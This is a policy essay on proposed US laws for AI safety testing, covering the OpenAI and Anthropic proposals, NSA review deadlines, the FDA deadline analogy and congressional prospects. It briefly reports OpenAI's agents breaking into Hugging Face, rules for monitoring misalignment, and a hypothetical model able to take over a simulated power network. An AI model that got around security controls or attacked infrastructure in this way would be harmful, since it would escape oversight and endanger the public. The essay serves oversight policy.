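In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) lists the rules OpenAI requested on 9 September: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory alignment tests before deployment. The list does not include testing by government scientists. Stanciuc points out that it resembles rules the EU had just agreed to scale back.

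Some of these requirements would burden OpenAI. For example, it would have had to give notice when its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The compulsory alignment tests would be a greater burden on a competitor with few alignment researchers, since OpenAI already runs such tests and has outside assessors looking at their quality.

Anthropic has gone further by circulating a full draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it builds on a June plan limited to companies that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model over a biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk,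 and no other agency could suspend the model.

The draft would place relatively little burden on Anthropic, which already publishes risk reports and lets METR work inside the company. Google and Meta, which have published thin reports on some models, might have to do more. The draft would also require the Commerce Department to go to a judge to get a developer's models taken offline. That would protect all developers, but Anthropic is the one that has needed it, because in June the department got its models taken offline with a letter.

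Smaller companies would pay nothing until they crossed the threshold, but then the cost could be steep. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year regardless of company size, it would take 0.5% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 10% from one that earns $500 million. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by reserving the most expensive duties for companies above $5 billion.

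The two companies' proposals don't look ruinous to them, although WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The proposals would put into law much of what the companies already do and, in Anthropic's case, replace a patchwork of state rules with one set that it helped to write. A company can ask for a good rule out of self-interest, so this isn't a reason to reject the proposals, but it is a reason for Congress to look hardest at what they leave out, including, in both cases, a government tester.

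### A model on the American AI Security Act's clock

Suppose the American AI Security Act is law, and a developer finishes a model it wants to release in the summer of 2028. On 1 June the developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and the NSA has until 1 July.

In the third week the testers find that the model can sometimes take over a simulated power company's network. They don't yet know how often, or whether the public version's safeguards would stop it. They get only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. They use it, and the new deadline is 31 July.

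Under this bill, if the NSA finishes by then and recommends stronger safeguards, the company generally has to put them in place before releasing the model. If the NSA doesn't finish, the company can release the model the next day with whatever safeguards it likes. The testers then lose their power over the release, even though they know more about the danger than anyone else in government.

Releasing a model by default when its review runs late makes some sense, because otherwise an agency could block the model forever by never deciding, and the company would have no decision to appeal. The default also makes the government bear the consequences of its own understaffing. But the public bears them too, because a review is most likely to run late when the model is unusually capable or the NSA has too many models to review.

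That second problem could arise quickly. If five developers each submitted four models or major updates a year, the NSA would have 20 reviews a year. If each took 60 days, three or four would be running at any time, and each would need specialists in hacking and in several kinds of weapon. Judging by the timelines UK AISI planned for in 2024, the first 30 days are about enough for an ordinary model, and 60 may not be enough for a surprising one.

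A company could also exploit the default by answering the NSA's questions slowly. The Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, could prevent this by starting the clock only when the NSA has everything it needs and stopping it while the company owes an answer.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The United States has tried approval by default before. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, wasn't satisfied with the safety data and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted, the 60 days started again. She still hadn't approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors linked it to severe birth defects,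 which affected some 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended the default, and companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval since then.

Reviews became slow, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. These were initially 12 months for most new drugs and six for urgent ones. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers studied the effects in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

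| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A "black box", the FDA's most serious warning label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide, mainly because the FDA approves few drugs a year and few of them later have problems, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter's team defended the finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines cut short the agency's late deliberations.

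Harder cases may take longer, so the drugs that reach the deadline may have been riskier all along. Faster reviews also have benefits. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives by getting drugs to them sooner. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000. Another study that year, by Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, found no sign that faster reviews in themselves caused more serious side effects. Carpenter's claim is about the rush before a deadline, not speed itself, so this finding doesn't contradict it.

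The evidence therefore gives decent support for worrying about deadlines but poor support for abolishing them. It probably understates the problem for AI in one respect, because an FDA reviewer who misses a deadline can still refuse the drug, while an NSA reviewer would have no power to refuse a model on day 61. Officials facing that deadline might let a model through without careful review, or send the company a long list of hasty recommendations to keep some control.

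In another respect, the comparison with drugs is too pessimistic. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards within days of learning about a flaw, or switch the model off, which is easier than recalling pills from patients. A developer can't do either with an open-weight model once it has released the weights.

Congress could keep the deadline and change what happens when the NSA misses it. For example, the company could release the model only to trusted partners until the review ended, or the NSA could get more time if it explained the delay in writing to the intelligence committees. Either change would put some pressure on both sides to finish the review.

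### The case for a legal duty

A testing law would hold all competitors to the same minimum standard, so a careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that releases models without waiting for testers. The strongest counterargument is that Congress might also override state laws, which would prevent states from requiring more. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override in the Great American AI Act a "generational mistake". But a federal testing requirement doesn't need an override. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would replace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

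A law would also make the government's own conduct easier to check. The voluntary framework is unpublished, and outsiders have had to sue for its terms. A statute is public, and Congress could use it to specify who tests models, what they test for, and what officials must publish afterwards. Even then, the NSA would classify much of what it found, and the FRONTIER Act exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, although companies would have to publish redacted copies. Still, voters could read the law and object to its exemptions.

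Finally, testers would no longer depend on a company's goodwill. Gottheimer argued in June that the voluntary order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He praised Anthropic for working with the government over Mythos but added that officials couldn't count on every company to do the same. Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the big American developers do cooperate, and that a company forced to take part may hand over the model and explain nothing. This is a real risk, since testers depend on engineers to tell them how to get the best out of a model. The right remedy is access to records, staff and systems as well as to the model, which the FRONTIER Act gives only to private auditors and verifiers.

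### Objections

Delay is the most common objection, and a serious one. UK AISI found that closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a 60-day review would use up about 30% to 50% of that lead. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks couldn't use the new model to find weaknesses in their own systems. But officials could give these defenders access during the review, as Executive Order 14409 already envisages for its trusted partners. The industry has also accepted some delay before. The White House's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations from the start.

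Some people worry that a law would entrench the largest companies, because only they can afford the lawyers and testers. Thresholds that exempt smaller companies mostly solve this problem, but they can also exempt a company with a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's audits, for example, apply only above $50 million of revenue. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and almost no revenue would escape them, though it would still have to report incidents and obey an emergency order. A trigger based on what a model can do, as in the American AI Security Act, would close this gap better if the regulations define it well.

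Another objection is that no test can yet prove a model safe. A legal pass mark would therefore be a mistake for now, because companies would train towards it and the public would trust it too much. A law that only required companies to submit their models for testing would be much easier to defend. It would commit the government to examining the models, and the NSA's recommendations could change as methods improve.

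The most serious objection is political misuse. An administration that can delay a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and the export controls on Anthropic make this concern plausible. But the government imposed those controls without a testing law, and a good law could reduce the danger by limiting how officials may act. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, give the company a hearing and publish final orders.

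Even so, the protection is incomplete. A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A provisional order can last 45 days, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. An official could also claim to be acting on some other ground, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic's draft, in which only a judge can halt a model, is safer on this point, but it would be slower in a real emergency.

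Open-weight models are the hardest case for a testing law. No American law can make Moonshot or DeepSeek send a model to the NSA before publishing it abroad. If the most dangerous models came from abroad, testing American ones would achieve little. For now the closed American models are ahead, so officials can learn from testing them what open models will probably be able to do some months later. A legal requirement would also cover American developers that publish their weights. Testing before release matters more for their models than for any others, because it is the last chance to change anything, yet the voluntary framework reportedly leaves them out.

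### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The majority will be friendlier, because Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Cantwell could return to the chair of the Commerce Committee, where Cruz has controlled the agenda, and Trahan may push ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also predicts that Senator Mark Warner, who may lead the Intelligence Committee, will press for a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

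President Trump is still the main obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed with each other. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats could start with a few Republicans, such as Lawler and Hawley, but there are not yet enough to override a veto.

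AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats on which core ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so it offers little basis for a testing law.

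Public opinion may help more. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Trump might also find it awkward to veto a bill requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors, since he has already signed an accord with six companies that includes the same commitment. A requirement to let the government test models would be harder to get past him, because his June order ruled out compulsory approval before release.
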